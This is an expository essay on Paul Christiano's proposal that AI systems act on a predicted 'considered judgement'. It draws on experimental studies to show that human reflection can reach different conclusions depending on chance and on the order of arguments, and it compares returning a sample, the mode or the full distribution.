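# Predicting human reflection that can end in different conclusions

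## The proposal to predict a considered judgement, and why it has more than one answer

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. But people often cannot say what they want, and on hard questions they change their minds as they think. Several proposals would therefore have an AI system act on the opinion a person would reach at the end of that thinking. Someone deciding how to spend a large bequest, for example, may hold one opinion within a minute and another after a week of reading, calculating and arguing with friends. Under these proposals, the system should go by the later opinion. A person's *considered judgement* on a question is the answer they would give after a specified process of reflection.

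Nobody can spend a week on every question a machine has to settle. The proposals therefore add a *predictor*, an algorithm that forecasts what the person would answer after reflection. The machine acts on that forecast. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* describes the target as judgement that takes a long time because it involves serial reasoning, reasoning about how to reason, experiments and discussions with experts. The machine would take the action that the person would approve of most after such slow judgement.

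Even with a specified process of reflection, the same person could reach different answers to the same question. Their answer may depend on how the question is worded, the order in which they see the arguments, and which thoughts happen to occur to them. A forecast of their considered judgement therefore has to give a probability for each of several possible answers.

### Where the proposal comes from

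Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked the idea out in most detail in *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay that survives on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. In an earlier piece, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he tried to make precise what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means giving a machine its goal by describing a process that would find the goal, without listing what the goal contains. Another proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, in which a machine acts on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought further. Christiano claimed that his formalisation was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously end terribly if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not believe that it solved the problem of controlling AI.

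Arbital's copy of the later essay is undated, but the essay most likely dates from between the spring of 2012 and the first weeks of 2016. In it, Christiano mentions problems that Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev had raised with "an earlier definition of enlightened judgment", probably the one in the post of 21 April 2012. The essay is also one of 41 posts listed in Christiano (2016), *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, an index page on Arbital last edited on 2 February of that year. The page gives Medium as the original place of publication, so the copy on Arbital is a reprint.

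*Indirect decision theory*, another post from the same blog, suggests how a machine would use the prediction. Christiano scores each possible action by how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection, and the machine takes the action with the highest expected score. He prefers scoring actions to scoring whole possible worlds, partly because worlds are so large and strange that a person might have to become somebody quite different to judge them.

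### How the machine works

Christiano starts from the strong assumption that somebody already has a very good prediction algorithm, which he calls Predict. It takes a sequence of observations and returns a prediction of the next one. Predict is based on a prior, which is a starting assignment of probabilities to all sequences of zeros and ones. It draws each new digit at random, using the probabilities that the prior implies given the digits so far. Christiano also assumes that Predict can make reasonable forecasts of its own behaviour, and that there is a source of random numbers it cannot predict.

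In Christiano's proposal, the algorithm has to predict what a person would answer if given a question Q and a few days to respond. Questions and answers are files of at most a gigabyte each on one particular computer. During those days, the person may write programs, run experiments, consult a friend or use an oracle, J, which immediately answers any other question. Christiano uses R[Q|J] to mean the person's final answer to Q when J is available.

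The oracle is included because hard questions depend on other questions. How long a flight will take depends on the weather, the congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which in turn depends on that of each member. A person who could look up the right answer to every such sub-question would do much better on the main one. For example, a person asked whether White wins from some chess position can go through White's moves and ask J about the position after each. If J is right about all of those, the person will be right about the first position, even without much talent for chess. In this sense R[J], the person with the oracle at hand, is an improved version of J.

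Christiano proposes that J should return the person's considered judgement about the sub-question, which is whatever the person would have written if the same process had started from there. This definition is circular, and he restates it as a condition. J reflects the person's considered judgement if J = R[J], meaning that for every question, the oracle returns what the person would write with that oracle available. Further reflection then leaves the answers unchanged, which he calls reflective equilibrium, a term borrowed from philosophy.

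The Arbital essay builds such a J from Predict using a log, L, of past questions and the person's answers. In the first version, J(Q) is Predict(L + Q). The algorithm appends the question to the log and predicts what comes next. Every question in the log is followed by the person's own answer, so a good prediction of the next entry is a prediction of the person's answer to Q. With probability 1%, the system also picks a random question, the person actually spends the days on it, and the system adds the question and answer to the log.

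Christiano then identifies two problems with this version. A question picked uniformly from all possible files is almost always gibberish, so a predictor could answer 99.999% of such questions correctly and still get every meaningful one wrong, and the failure would not show up in the log. The person also may not answer a meaningful question normally, because someone who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a question about scientific method has good reason to suspect that something is going on.

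His fix is to have Predict supply the training questions as well. A marker precedes each entry in the log. The marker 0 means that a question and then its answer follow, and 1 means that only a question follows. J(Q) becomes Predict(L + [0] + Q). When a question Q₀ comes in and the 1% chance comes up, the procedure is as follows:

1. The system computes J(Q₀).
2. It draws a training question Q from Predict(L + [1]), in other words from the forecast of what sort of question usually comes up.
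3. The person reflects on Q for a few days, with J available throughout, and writes R[Q|J].
4. The system picks at random one of the questions, Q*, that J had to answer in step 1 or step 3. It tosses a fair coin. On heads it adds marker 0, Q and the person's answer to the log; on tails it adds marker 1 and Q*.

If Predict is good at forecasting questions, the questions it trains on now have the same distribution as those J receives in use. The person reflects on a different question of the same general kind as Q₀, and does not check the answer to Q₀ itself. Because of the coin flip in step 4, only half of these reflections produce an answer, about one for every two hundred incoming questions.

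Christiano uses a method similar to the 1% rule in *Human in the counterfactual loop*. A coin toss decides whether the system actually consults the human. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what feedback the human would give if it came up heads, and uses that prediction as its input. As long as the predictor cannot foresee the toss, predicting the result of a hypothetical consultation is an ordinary conditional forecast, and real consultations provide training data for it. The 1% rule applies the same method to reflection. The person rarely reflects, but nobody can tell in advance when they will, so the forecast has to be good every time.

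Christiano concludes that if Predict makes perfect predictions, then J(Q) = Predict(L + [0] + Q) = R[Q|J], and J is the person's considered judgement. One can then give J the question "What should the machine do?" and build a machine that carries out the answer.

### Where randomness enters

Christiano's definitions are looser than that chain of equals signs, which reads as though each question had one answer and Predict found it.

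Predict samples the next entry at random, using the probabilities it has worked out. It does not return the most probable entry or a table of probabilities. J(Q) can therefore differ between two calls with the same log if the person might write one of several things about Q. If the person would always write the same thing, and Predict has learnt this, every call gives the same answer.

Christiano stipulates that there is no randomness in the person's answer. He notes that what the person writes depends on the person and the surroundings as well as on Q and J, "but let's hold those fixed". Each time the person decides something, "it's the same two days unfolding over and over again", with only the question and J changed. R can then count as a function with one output for each input. This idealisation is legitimate, but the log doesn't satisfy it. Predict learns from real answers, and each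 of those comes from different days in the person's life, with a different mood, different news and different friends at hand. Christiano partly concedes this later in the Arbital essay, when he suggests adding sensor readings to the log so that Predict keeps up with its surroundings. He writes that Predict's predictions will not be as good if the considered judgement depends on context it lacks.

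Even with the two days frozen, there can be more than one answer, because the consistent J may itself have to be random. Christiano states that at least one J with J = R[J] always exists, though it may be "randomized" (a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a J exists). For example, suppose a contrary person always answers a certain yes-or-no question by calling J on that same question and writing the opposite. No J with a definite answer is consistent, because the person writes no if J returns yes, and yes if J returns no. Now suppose J returns yes with probability p. The person writes yes when J returns no, which happens with probability 1 − p. J is consistent when p = 1 − p, so it must return yes with probability ½.

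In this case J = R[J] holds because the pair of probabilities matches, even though the person always writes something different from what J has just returned. Once R is random, the condition has to mean that, for every question q and every answer a, the probability that J returns a equals the probability that the person, with J at hand, ends by writing a. "Further reflection leaves the views unchanged" then means that further reflection leaves the probabilities unchanged, though any one course of reflection may come out differently from the last. Similarly, a perfect Predict has the right probabilities, but the answer it draws on a given occasion may differ from the one the person would have reached.

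Predict's probabilities can also spread over several answers because the AI does not know enough about the person, even if the person's own answer would not vary. Jessica Taylor separates this uncertainty from randomness in the person in *Predicting HCH using expert advice*, a post about HCH ("humans consulting HCH", a model in which a person answers questions with the help of predicted copies of themselves). She treats the true human as a function from a question to a distribution over answers, and gives quantum uncertainty as a possible reason for the spread. The AI has only an approximation of that function, which can be random where the human is not. In her example, the AI does not know the favourite colour of a man named Bob. The real Bob would give the same answer if asked twice, but two independent samples from the AI's model of him would differ fairly often.

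From here on, *chance* means variation between courses of reflection of the same person, and *ignorance* means what the predictor does not know about that person. A prediction of 50% blue and 50% green may mean that Bob's reflection could end in either answer, or that the AI knows too little about him. A few more facts about Bob would remove the ignorance, but no number of such facts would remove the chance. When Christiano writes in *Indirect decision theory* that a machine can behave sensibly while it is "uncertain about what we'd come up with", he seems to mean ignorance, since he assumes a single outcome that the machine could learn about. With chance, there is no such outcome until somebody does the reflecting.

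### Runs, setups and the weights between them

A *run* is one complete course of reflection, from the question to a final answer. The *setup* is everything somebody has to decide before a run starts, including the wording of the question, the order in which the person meets the arguments, the time allowed, and who or what is there to help. Christiano's setup includes a few days, a computer, the oracle and perhaps a friend, and he acknowledges that the details matter. He says that his judgement would not be reasonable if he had to answer within seconds, and that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would be no better than the same child's knee-jerk reaction. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an article in the journal Distill, similarly argues that some ways of asking a question yield worse answers than others, because they interact differently with people's cognitive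 and ethical biases.

Some of these differences are unsurprising, because a person with more time or a better-read friend may learn more and therefore reach another conclusion. Differences that come from the order of the arguments are harder to explain. Reflection shows *path dependence* when the final answer depends on its order or route, even though the same information is available at the end.

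A definition cannot guarantee that a person's considered judgement will be the same whatever the order of the arguments. One might object that an answer which depends on the order is not yet a considered judgement, because a person who had really weighed everything would no longer be affected by it. In a similar spirit, Cailloux and Meinard (2018), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, offer decision theory a formal definition on which a person's deliberated judgement must come out of a careful examination of arguments and counter-arguments, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. They do not assume that the framework always applies. They set out the conditions under which one may assume that a valid model of someone's deliberated judgement exists, examine how far those conditions can be relaxed, and explain how to test such a model empirically. That seems the right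 attitude to the objection, since some people may reach the same answer to some questions whatever the order, but we would have to find this out about them.

Where the roads do lead to different places, the probability of an answer depends on how one combines the setups. Write P(a | q, s) for the probability that a run on question q under setup s ends in answer a. Give each setup s a share w(s), none of them negative and all of them adding up to 1. Then

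P(a | q) = Σₛ w(s) · P(a | q, s),

where the sum runs over all the setups. The left-hand side, taken for every answer a, is the *answer distribution*. The shares w(s) are the *setup weights*.

Of the two factors on the right, only P(a | q, s) is a fact about the person, though it may be hard to measure. It is the share of runs that would end in answer a if the reflection were repeated many times under setup s. Somebody has to choose w(s), the weight given to each way of arranging the reflection, because no number of runs can determine it. "The same two days" is an extreme choice, since it puts all the weight on a single setup and also fixes the chance events within it.

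Leaving the matter to the data still requires someone to make a decision. Suppose that half of the training days in Christiano's scheme present the arguments in one order and half in another. If the log does not record the order, Predict will learn an even mixture of the resulting answers, so whoever scheduled the training days has chosen the weights. If the log does record it, Predict can forecast the answer for either order, but whoever queries it has to specify which. One could measure how often people meet each order in ordinary life, but using that frequency as the weight is still a choice, and a debatable one where the loudest advocate determines which argument people hear first.

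Equal weights depend on how one counts the setups, although they look neutral. Two orders of argument, for example, would each get half the weight. But if the first order exists in two wordings and each wording counts as a separate setup, the first order gets two thirds of the weight, even though the choice of wording makes no difference to anybody.

### A running example

An example with invented numbers makes this easier to follow. A person reflects on a question that has three possible conclusions, A, B and C. (In Christiano's scheme an answer is a file of up to a gigabyte, and two runs would hardly ever produce the same file, so each letter stands for all the files that reach the same conclusion.) The person sees all the same arguments in every run, but in one of two orders. The predictor knows everything there is to know about the person, which rules out ignorance as a factor.

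| Conclusion | Order 1 | Order 2 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The spread within the column for order 1 is due to chance, since four runs in ten reach a conclusion other than A even when the order is fixed. The difference between the columns for the two orders comes from path dependence. The last column is calculated with the formula, which for conclusion A gives 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.42.

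A is then the *mode*, the single most probable answer, although it falls short of a majority. How firmly does it hold that place? Let w be the weight on order 1, so that order 2 has 1 − w. Then

P(A) = 0.24 + 0.36w,

P(B) = 0.46 − 0.16w,

P(C) = 0.30 − 0.20w.

A is more probable than B when 0.52w is greater than 0.22, or when w is above about 0.42. At that weight, A and B each have a probability of about 0.39. Below it, B is the most probable conclusion, and C is never the most probable at any weight. Moving w from 0.50, where the weights are equal, to 0.40 changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.384, 0.396 and 0.22. Each changes by less than four percentage points, but the most probable conclusion changes from A to B, even though the person's dispositions are the same. With w at two thirds, as in the recount that found a second wording of order 1, A would lead B by 0.48 to about 0.35.

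So even with a faultless predictor, a complete account of the person and weights that everyone accepts, someone must still decide what the predictor should return to the machine. It can return a *sample*, one answer drawn at random from the answer distribution, as Predict does. At equal weights, the machine would then receive A in 42% of cases, B in 38% and C in 20%. It can return the *mode*, the most probable answer, which would always be A at those weights. Or it can return the *full distribution*, every answer or group of answers with its probability, and the machine or the people in charge of it must then decide how to use those probabilities.

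## How much human reflection varies

The percentages in the running example are invented. If a real person's reflection nearly always led to the same conclusion, it would hardly matter whether a predictor returned a sample, the mode or the full distribution. Measuring the real percentages would require putting someone through the same reflection many times and wiping their memory after each run, which nobody can do. Psychologists and economists have instead asked the same person the same question several times, which gives some idea of how much chance affects the answer. They have also given similar people the same material in different orders or wordings, which gives some idea of how much the setup matters. These experiments last between a few minutes and a few weeks, and none involves anything like the idealised reflection that Christiano describes.

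### The same question asked again

Gambles are a good place to start because a person can choose between the same two gambles twice without learning anything in between. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten choices, each between two lotteries that paid out on the roll of a four-sided die. In the first part of the session, they repeated the questions far apart and without warning. In a later part, they asked seven of the ten questions three times in a row, and the students knew in advance that they would. Only one round from the two parts, picked at random, counted for money.

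When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once, and 71% did so even when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all the switching happened on four "hard" questions, in which neither lottery was clearly better.

The difficulty of a question did not depend only on how close the two lotteries were in average value. In one pair, the first lottery paid 17 or 18 tokens and the second always paid 17. Their averages differed by half a token, but only 6% of the students wavered, because the first lottery never paid less than the second. In another pair, the averages were more than seven tokens apart, but one lottery had the higher top prize and the other had the higher minimum payout, and 48% wavered.

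Moral questions show a similar divide between clear cases and contested ones. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers repeated six of the pairs, swapping the patients left and right and reordering their features so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. In the larger of two studies, which analysed data from 52 participants, each of these pairs appeared twice a session.

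Stability here is the share of times that a participant chose whichever patient in a pair they chose more often, so it can range from 50% to 100%. Someone who tossed a coin every time would average about 59% over twenty presentations, because one patient would usually come out ahead by luck. Stability was at least 99% on the three uncontroversial pairs. On the three controversial pairs it averaged between 86% and 88%, and individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

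Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, used six dilemmas in which saving five people requires one person to die. Their 288 participants rated each sacrifice on a seven-point scale, from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and rated it again six to eight days later. Each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so order cannot explain the changes. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. This share ranged from 8% for the most stable dilemma to 20% for the least stable. Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by 3.6 points on average, more than half the length of the scale, so most of these changes were not small shifts around the midpoint.

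Ratings of dilemmas about killing one person to save five are about as stable as answers to other moral questionnaires, even though the dilemmas are unusual. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list other moral questionnaires with correlations from 0.44 to 0.82. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared the dilemmas with two questionnaires about general moral statements and found all three similarly stable.

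These studies report their results in different units, but a little arithmetic puts them on one scale: how often would two answers from the same person to the same question differ? For the lotteries, if somebody's three answers are not all alike, then two of the three possible pairs of answers differ. The share of differing pairs is therefore two thirds of the share of students who wavered. For the kidneys, a participant who picks a favourite with probability p gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). If p has mean m and standard deviation s across participants, the average is

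2[m(1 − m) − s²].

For the first controversial pair, m is 0.858 and s is 0.141, which gives about 0.20.

| Study | Question | Pairs of answers that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Agranov and Ortoleva | Hard lottery choices, far apart | 26–34% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | Hard lottery choices, in a row | 22–32% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Controversial kidney choices | 17–20% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | Uncontroversial kidney choices | Under 2% |
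| *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* | Sacrificial dilemmas, a week apart | 8–20% |

The last row counts only ratings that crossed the midpoint. The figures for lotteries fit older research. *Noise in Cognition*, by Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, cites a review in which people reversed about 25% of their choices between gambles of similar value. Some of these reversals could be due to drift, since people tend to become more cautious as they repeat the same choices. An analysis that allowed for this drift still found that more than 14% of repeated choices were inconsistent.

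On contested questions, roughly a tenth to a third of repeated answers differ, and on clear ones almost none do. That is much less variation than in order 1 of the running example, where two runs would reach different conclusions 54% of the time. But these studies mostly offered two options, and someone who writes a free answer after several days has many more ways to reach a different conclusion.

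The kidney data also help to separate chance from a lack of information about the participant. On one controversial pair, participants as a group chose the first patient 52.9% of the time, so a predictor with no information about the individual participant could do no better than forecast 53% to 47%. But two answers from the same participant differed only about 19% of the time, compared with about 50% for two answers picked at random from the whole pool. Roughly three fifths of the apparent spread therefore comes from differences between people, and more information about the participant would remove it. The other two fifths comes from the same person answering differently on different occasions, and would remain even with that information.

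Boerstler and colleagues also used a less direct method, which makes people look less different from one another. They fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and compared what the models would choose across all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same participant from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of different participants agreed on about 73%. But some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few answers. When the researchers invented a participant who always followed a fixed rule, models of that participant's sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

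### Slips, hedges and changes of mind

Whether a switch is evidence about a person's considered judgement depends on why they switched. Someone who clicks the wrong button has not reached a different conclusion, but a predictor trained on the log would learn from the click as if they had.

Participants in the kidney study seem to have found the question difficult when they switched answers, and slips and haste do not explain much of the switching. A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds for one controversial pair, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers. And they switched more when the two patients had similar priorities, which Boerstler and colleagues inferred from the participants' other answers. The correlation between stability and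 the gap in priority was 0.43.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether people had changed their minds for a reason by asking their participants back for a third round. Among the 241 participants analyzed, those who had changed their answer between the first and second rounds were more likely to change it again before the third. The odds of crossing the midpoint were about five times as high for those who had crossed it before. If an argument had persuaded them, they should have kept their new answer, and we should probably welcome the variation because the later answer would tend to be better. The repeated changes are what one would expect of people whose probabilities of giving either answer are close to even, and who in effect draw a new answer each week.

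Nearly half of the participants said that they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, but only 16% said that this had changed their mind about any of them. Those who said so, and whose ratings had moved, accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people are not very good at knowing why they changed their minds, so these reports are weak evidence by themselves. Together with the results of the third round, they make it hard to believe that most of the switching came from better reasons.

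When Agranov and Ortoleva asked students the same lottery question three times in a row, nearly all of those who gave different answers acknowledged it afterwards, and most said they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. For some questions, students could also pay one token (five cents) to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did so at least once. The researchers conclude that a wish to randomise was the main cause of the switching. To rule out rival explanations, they assume that a person's tastes do not shift between one question and an identical one asked immediately afterwards.

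If a person would rather toss a coin than choose, a probability of 50% for each option describes their attitude quite well, and a better predictor would have no hidden favourite to find. But some hedging may come from the experiment itself. A student who knows that three identical questions are coming can spread their answers over the three, which a person who reflects once for several days cannot do. Repeating a question several times in quick succession may therefore produce more variation than separate runs would.

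The remaining explanation is that thinking itself is noisy. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to combine several uncertain clues before giving an answer. The experimenters showed people the same clues again so that they could separate consistent mistakes from random ones. About two thirds of the noise came from randomness in combining the clues, rather than from misperceiving them or pressing the wrong key. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that the brain tries out one hypothesis after another, partly at random, and that each hypothesis tends to be similar to the last. If they are right, reflection is partly random even when people have a quiet room and a clear question.

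### Order and wording

Order is easier to study than chance because experimenters can control it. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of hypothetical cases to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" case, somebody can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the "footbridge" case, somebody can stop it by pushing a man into its path. Participants were more likely to judge the two acts morally alike if they saw the footbridge case first. The order effects were of similar size in all three groups, even though many of the philosophers must have known the cases well.

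Not all of this is path dependence in the sense defined earlier, because someone who judges the switch case first has less to go on than someone who has already seen the footbridge case. Participants' later answers are better evidence of path dependence. After judging both cases, they said whether they accepted some general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Everyone had read the same cases by then, but the order still influenced which principles the philosophers endorsed.

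Order had an uneven effect on principles. It influenced the philosophers' views on double effect and on moral luck (whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely), but not on whether harming is worse than failing to help. Non-philosophers showed the reverse pattern. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later paper, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), describes this as tentative evidence and says that such effects depend heavily on context.

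The later paper also tests whether reflection helps. It compares 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. As before, the order of the two trolley cases in each pair varied between participants. Participants also read about a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between a safe programme and a risky one. The safe programme was described either as saving 200 people or as resulting in 600 deaths, which is the same outcome. People generally prefer the safe programme when they read about lives saved, and the risky one when they read about deaths.

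Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect before answering. These participants were told to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they would respond to variants of the case or different descriptions of it. They then had to wait 15 seconds, with the case still on the screen, and were invited to take as long as they liked. These steps did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among participants who said that they knew the cases, that they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or that they were experts on the issues.

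We can infer little from a fifteen-second delay about what several days of reflection would do. The result for experts is more worrying, because someone who specialises in ethics may have thought about trolley cases on and off for twenty years, with access to colleagues and a library, which is about as close to long reflection as these experiments get. But a philosopher's quick rating in an online questionnaire may differ from the opinion they would defend in print, where consistency with past work matters, so experts' slower answers may be more stable.

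The way an experimenter asks for a judgement can also reverse how people rank two actions in a sacrificial dilemma, as Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals*, across six studies with 719 participants. This is awkward for a predictor, because somebody has to choose whether the person will rate the options one at a time or compare them side by side, and neither choice is obviously neutral.

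Most experiments on order and wording give one version to one group and the other version to another group, so they measure only the average shift. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that such designs alone cannot accurately estimate the size of these effects, and they ran a study in which the same people saw both versions. If 60% of one group chooses A and 50% of the other group does, and each person has a definite answer to each version, then at least 10% of people answer the two versions differently. But the true figure could be as high as 90%, if 50% of people switch away from A and 40% switch towards it. A small average effect is therefore compatible with a lot of path dependence in individuals.

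### When early steps shape later ones

Participants in these experiments mostly answer isolated questions. In a long reflection the person builds on earlier conclusions, so an early accident can have later consequences. A small invented example shows how. Suppose that somebody is drawn to three claims about the trolley:

1. It is right to divert the trolley.
2. It is wrong to push the man.
3. There is no morally important difference between the two acts.

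Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three together are not. Philosophers deal with such conflicts by going back and forth between principles and particular cases, revising either until they fit together. Suppose our person does this in the simplest way, by considering the claims in the order they come to mind and accepting each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. Then they always reject the third claim they consider. If that is claim 3, they conclude that there must be an important difference and look for it, perhaps finding the doctrine of double effect. If it is claim 2, they decide that pushing is right after all. If it is claim 1, they decide that diverting is wrong.

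There are six possible orders, and each conclusion follows from two of them. If the setups have equal weight, each conclusion has a probability of one third. More time would not change the person's conclusion, since they have stopped at a consistent set of beliefs and have no reason to reopen the question.

But the outcome depends on the revision rule as much as on the order. Suppose instead that the person waits until they have considered all three claims, then gives up the one they are least sure of. Every order then leads to the same conclusion, provided that order does not affect how sure they are, though the experiments on philosophers give some reason to think it may. Someone designing a process of reflection could therefore reduce path dependence by having the person keep a list of what they have rejected and return to it at the end. This would be one of the easier improvements to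 make to Christiano's several days of reflection.

Conversation can magnify early accidents too. A discussion might begin with one remark in favour of A and one in favour of B, after which each new speaker picks an earlier remark at random and adds another on the same side. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. After 98 further remarks, the number in favour of A is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 99. Within any one discussion, the share in favour of A settles down, because each new remark makes less difference than the last. But if the same group started again, the share would probably settle somewhere quite different.

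In real discussions, unlike in this model, people also respond to how good a remark is. The model is still useful because it separates two meanings of "convergence", which can mean that a person or group eventually stops changing its mind or that different runs end in the same place. In Pólya's urn, the mix of colors always settles, but different runs almost never settle on the same mix.

Christiano's condition J = R[J] concerns the first kind of convergence. A consistent J always exists, but there may be more than one. For the contrary person in the earlier example, who always writes the opposite of what J returns, exactly one J is consistent. For an obedient person, who looks up the question and copies whatever J returns, every possible J is consistent, including one that returns yes 73% of the time. Most people would be less obedient, but anyone who relies heavily on J's answers may have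 several equilibria, and the training process then helps determine which one they get.

### Whether longer reflection narrows the spread

In an online exchange about his approach to indirect normativity, Christiano wrote that he would let the deliberation go on long enough that one would expect it to have "converged adequately". He added that this requires being able to predict what will happen as the person reflects, but not understanding how their mind is built. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written on the difficulties of idealised values, is less hopeful about convergence. He calls this an empirical question but guesses that individual deliberators are fairly sensitive to where they start. Meeting the same books and friends in a different order might leave someone with very different values.

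The case for Christiano's view is easiest to see in a standard model of decisions, the drift diffusion model, which Agranov and Ortoleva use as one of their candidate explanations. The person adds up noisy pieces of evidence for and against an option until the total reaches a threshold, +b for yes or −b for no. If each moment of thought pushes the total towards yes by v on average, with random noise of variance 1, then in the continuous version of the model

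P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)).

A more careful person has a higher threshold. Suppose someone says yes 86% of the time, which is about how stable participants' answers were on a controversial pair in the kidney study. If they double their threshold, they will say yes 97% of the time, but they will think about 2.6 times as long on average. As the threshold keeps rising, the spread in their answers disappears.

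The benefit of raising the threshold depends on v, which measures how strongly the considerations favour one side. If someone says yes only 55% of the time, the considerations nearly balance. Doubling the threshold then makes them take about four times as long and raises the probability of a yes only to 60%. If the considerations balance exactly, v is zero and the probability stays at one half however long they think. Long reflection is therefore least effective on the questions where people's answers vary most, which are presumably the ones where one would want a considered judgement.

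The model also assumes that the noise at each moment is independent of earlier noise. Sanborn and colleagues report that human noise is correlated, because what a person thinks next resembles what they have just been thinking, sometimes over long stretches. If each thought had a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, and the correlation faded steadily from there, an average over a hundred thoughts would be about as reliable as an average over five independent ones. Reflection would still narrow the spread, but much more slowly. If v itself depends on what the person concluded earlier, as in the trolley example, the model no longer applies and the spread may never close.

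The experiments give a few hints about which of these is closer to the truth. In the third round of *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, the correlation between successive ratings rose from 0.66 to 0.74, and reversals fell from 14% to 12%. Judgments were therefore slightly more stable, though some participants had dropped out by then, and those who stayed may have been the steadier ones. For gambles, Sanborn and colleagues cite a study in which people were still substantially inconsistent between the eleventh and twelfth repetitions of the same choices. Agranov and Ortoleva considered whether their students were still discovering what they liked, but rejected the idea because so many were still switching late in the session.

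However, these studies tested repetition rather than reflection. Nobody spent the intervening week reading the literature, building a spreadsheet or arguing with an expert. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people sometimes changed their moral beliefs after encountering a compelling counter-argument. If every run included that argument, runs that would otherwise have reached different conclusions could converge. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also suggest a better test, in which participants would read arguments against their own judgements between rounds. A version that tested for convergence would assign people at random to different orders of the same arguments, give them several weeks, and check whether the gap between the groups was smaller at the end than after the first day.

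Even that experiment could show only how much order matters on average, not how often the same person would have reached a different conclusion by chance, because a person can consider a question for the first time only once.

On present evidence, Carlsmith's guess looks safer for contested moral questions. The spread is real, training in philosophy does not seem to reduce it, and time removes it only in models where the considerations lean clearly one way. Christiano could still be right about a large class of questions, especially those with a checkable answer, such as the chess position, where a person who goes wrong early has a good chance of finding out. For other questions, whoever builds the predictor should assume that reflection could end in any of several conclusions, each with substantial probability, unless someone has shown otherwise for that question.

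## What a sample, a mode and a full distribution each report

Suppose the predictor has worked out the exact answer distribution in the running example, with equal weight on the two orders: 0.42 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.20 for C. The designer still has to decide what the predictor should send to the machine that asked the question.

To produce a sample, the predictor picks a random number between 0 and 1. It returns A if the number is below 0.42, B if it is between 0.42 and 0.80, and C otherwise. The user receives one conclusion without its probability, so a user who receives C cannot tell whether the person would nearly always conclude C or would do so in one run out of five. The user can ask again, but two draws agree only 36% of the time (0.42² + 0.38² + 0.20²), and it takes many draws to learn the probabilities. After 100 draws, A would have appeared more often than B only about 65% of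 the time. It takes about 2,000 draws for the four-percentage-point gap between A and B to reach twice its standard error.

When the predictor reports the mode, it always returns A, the most probable of the three conclusions. This makes its output repeatable, but the user would also receive A if A's probability were 0.99, so they cannot tell that B was almost as probable.

To report the full distribution, the predictor returns all three numbers. The user can find the mode or draw a sample from them, but can't recover them from the mode or a single sample. The equal-weights figures combine the two orders, so the user can't see that the probability of A falls from 0.60 to 0.24 when the order changes. If the predictor does not know the person perfectly, the numbers also mix chance with the predictor's ignorance. The predictor could report each order separately, but the report would take longer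 to read.

### Which objective each output serves

Suppose that the person reflects once, for real, and we check whether the predictor's answer matches theirs. The mode is right 42% of the time. A sample is right only when two independent draws agree, which is 36% of the time. No other method beats the mode. If the predictor returns A, B and C with probabilities q(A), q(B) and q(C), its chance of a match is

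0.42 q(A) + 0.38 q(B) + 0.20 q(C),

which is a weighted average of the three true probabilities and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, a study of machine translation, Eikema and Aziz (2020) point out that choosing the mode amounts to giving full credit for an exact match and none for anything else. By that standard, an answer that differs from the person's in a trivial detail is as bad as one that would appal them.

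Judging a full distribution requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns the reported probabilities and the person's actual answer into a score. A rule that scores a report by the probability it gave to the person's answer rewards exaggeration. An honest report would score 0.42 if the person wrote A and 0.20 if they wrote C, and would average 0.36, while a report that gave A a probability of 1 would average 0.42. These are the same figures as for matching, because a report's average score equals the chance that a draw from it would match the person's answer. A predictor trained on this rule would learn to report the mode as a certainty.

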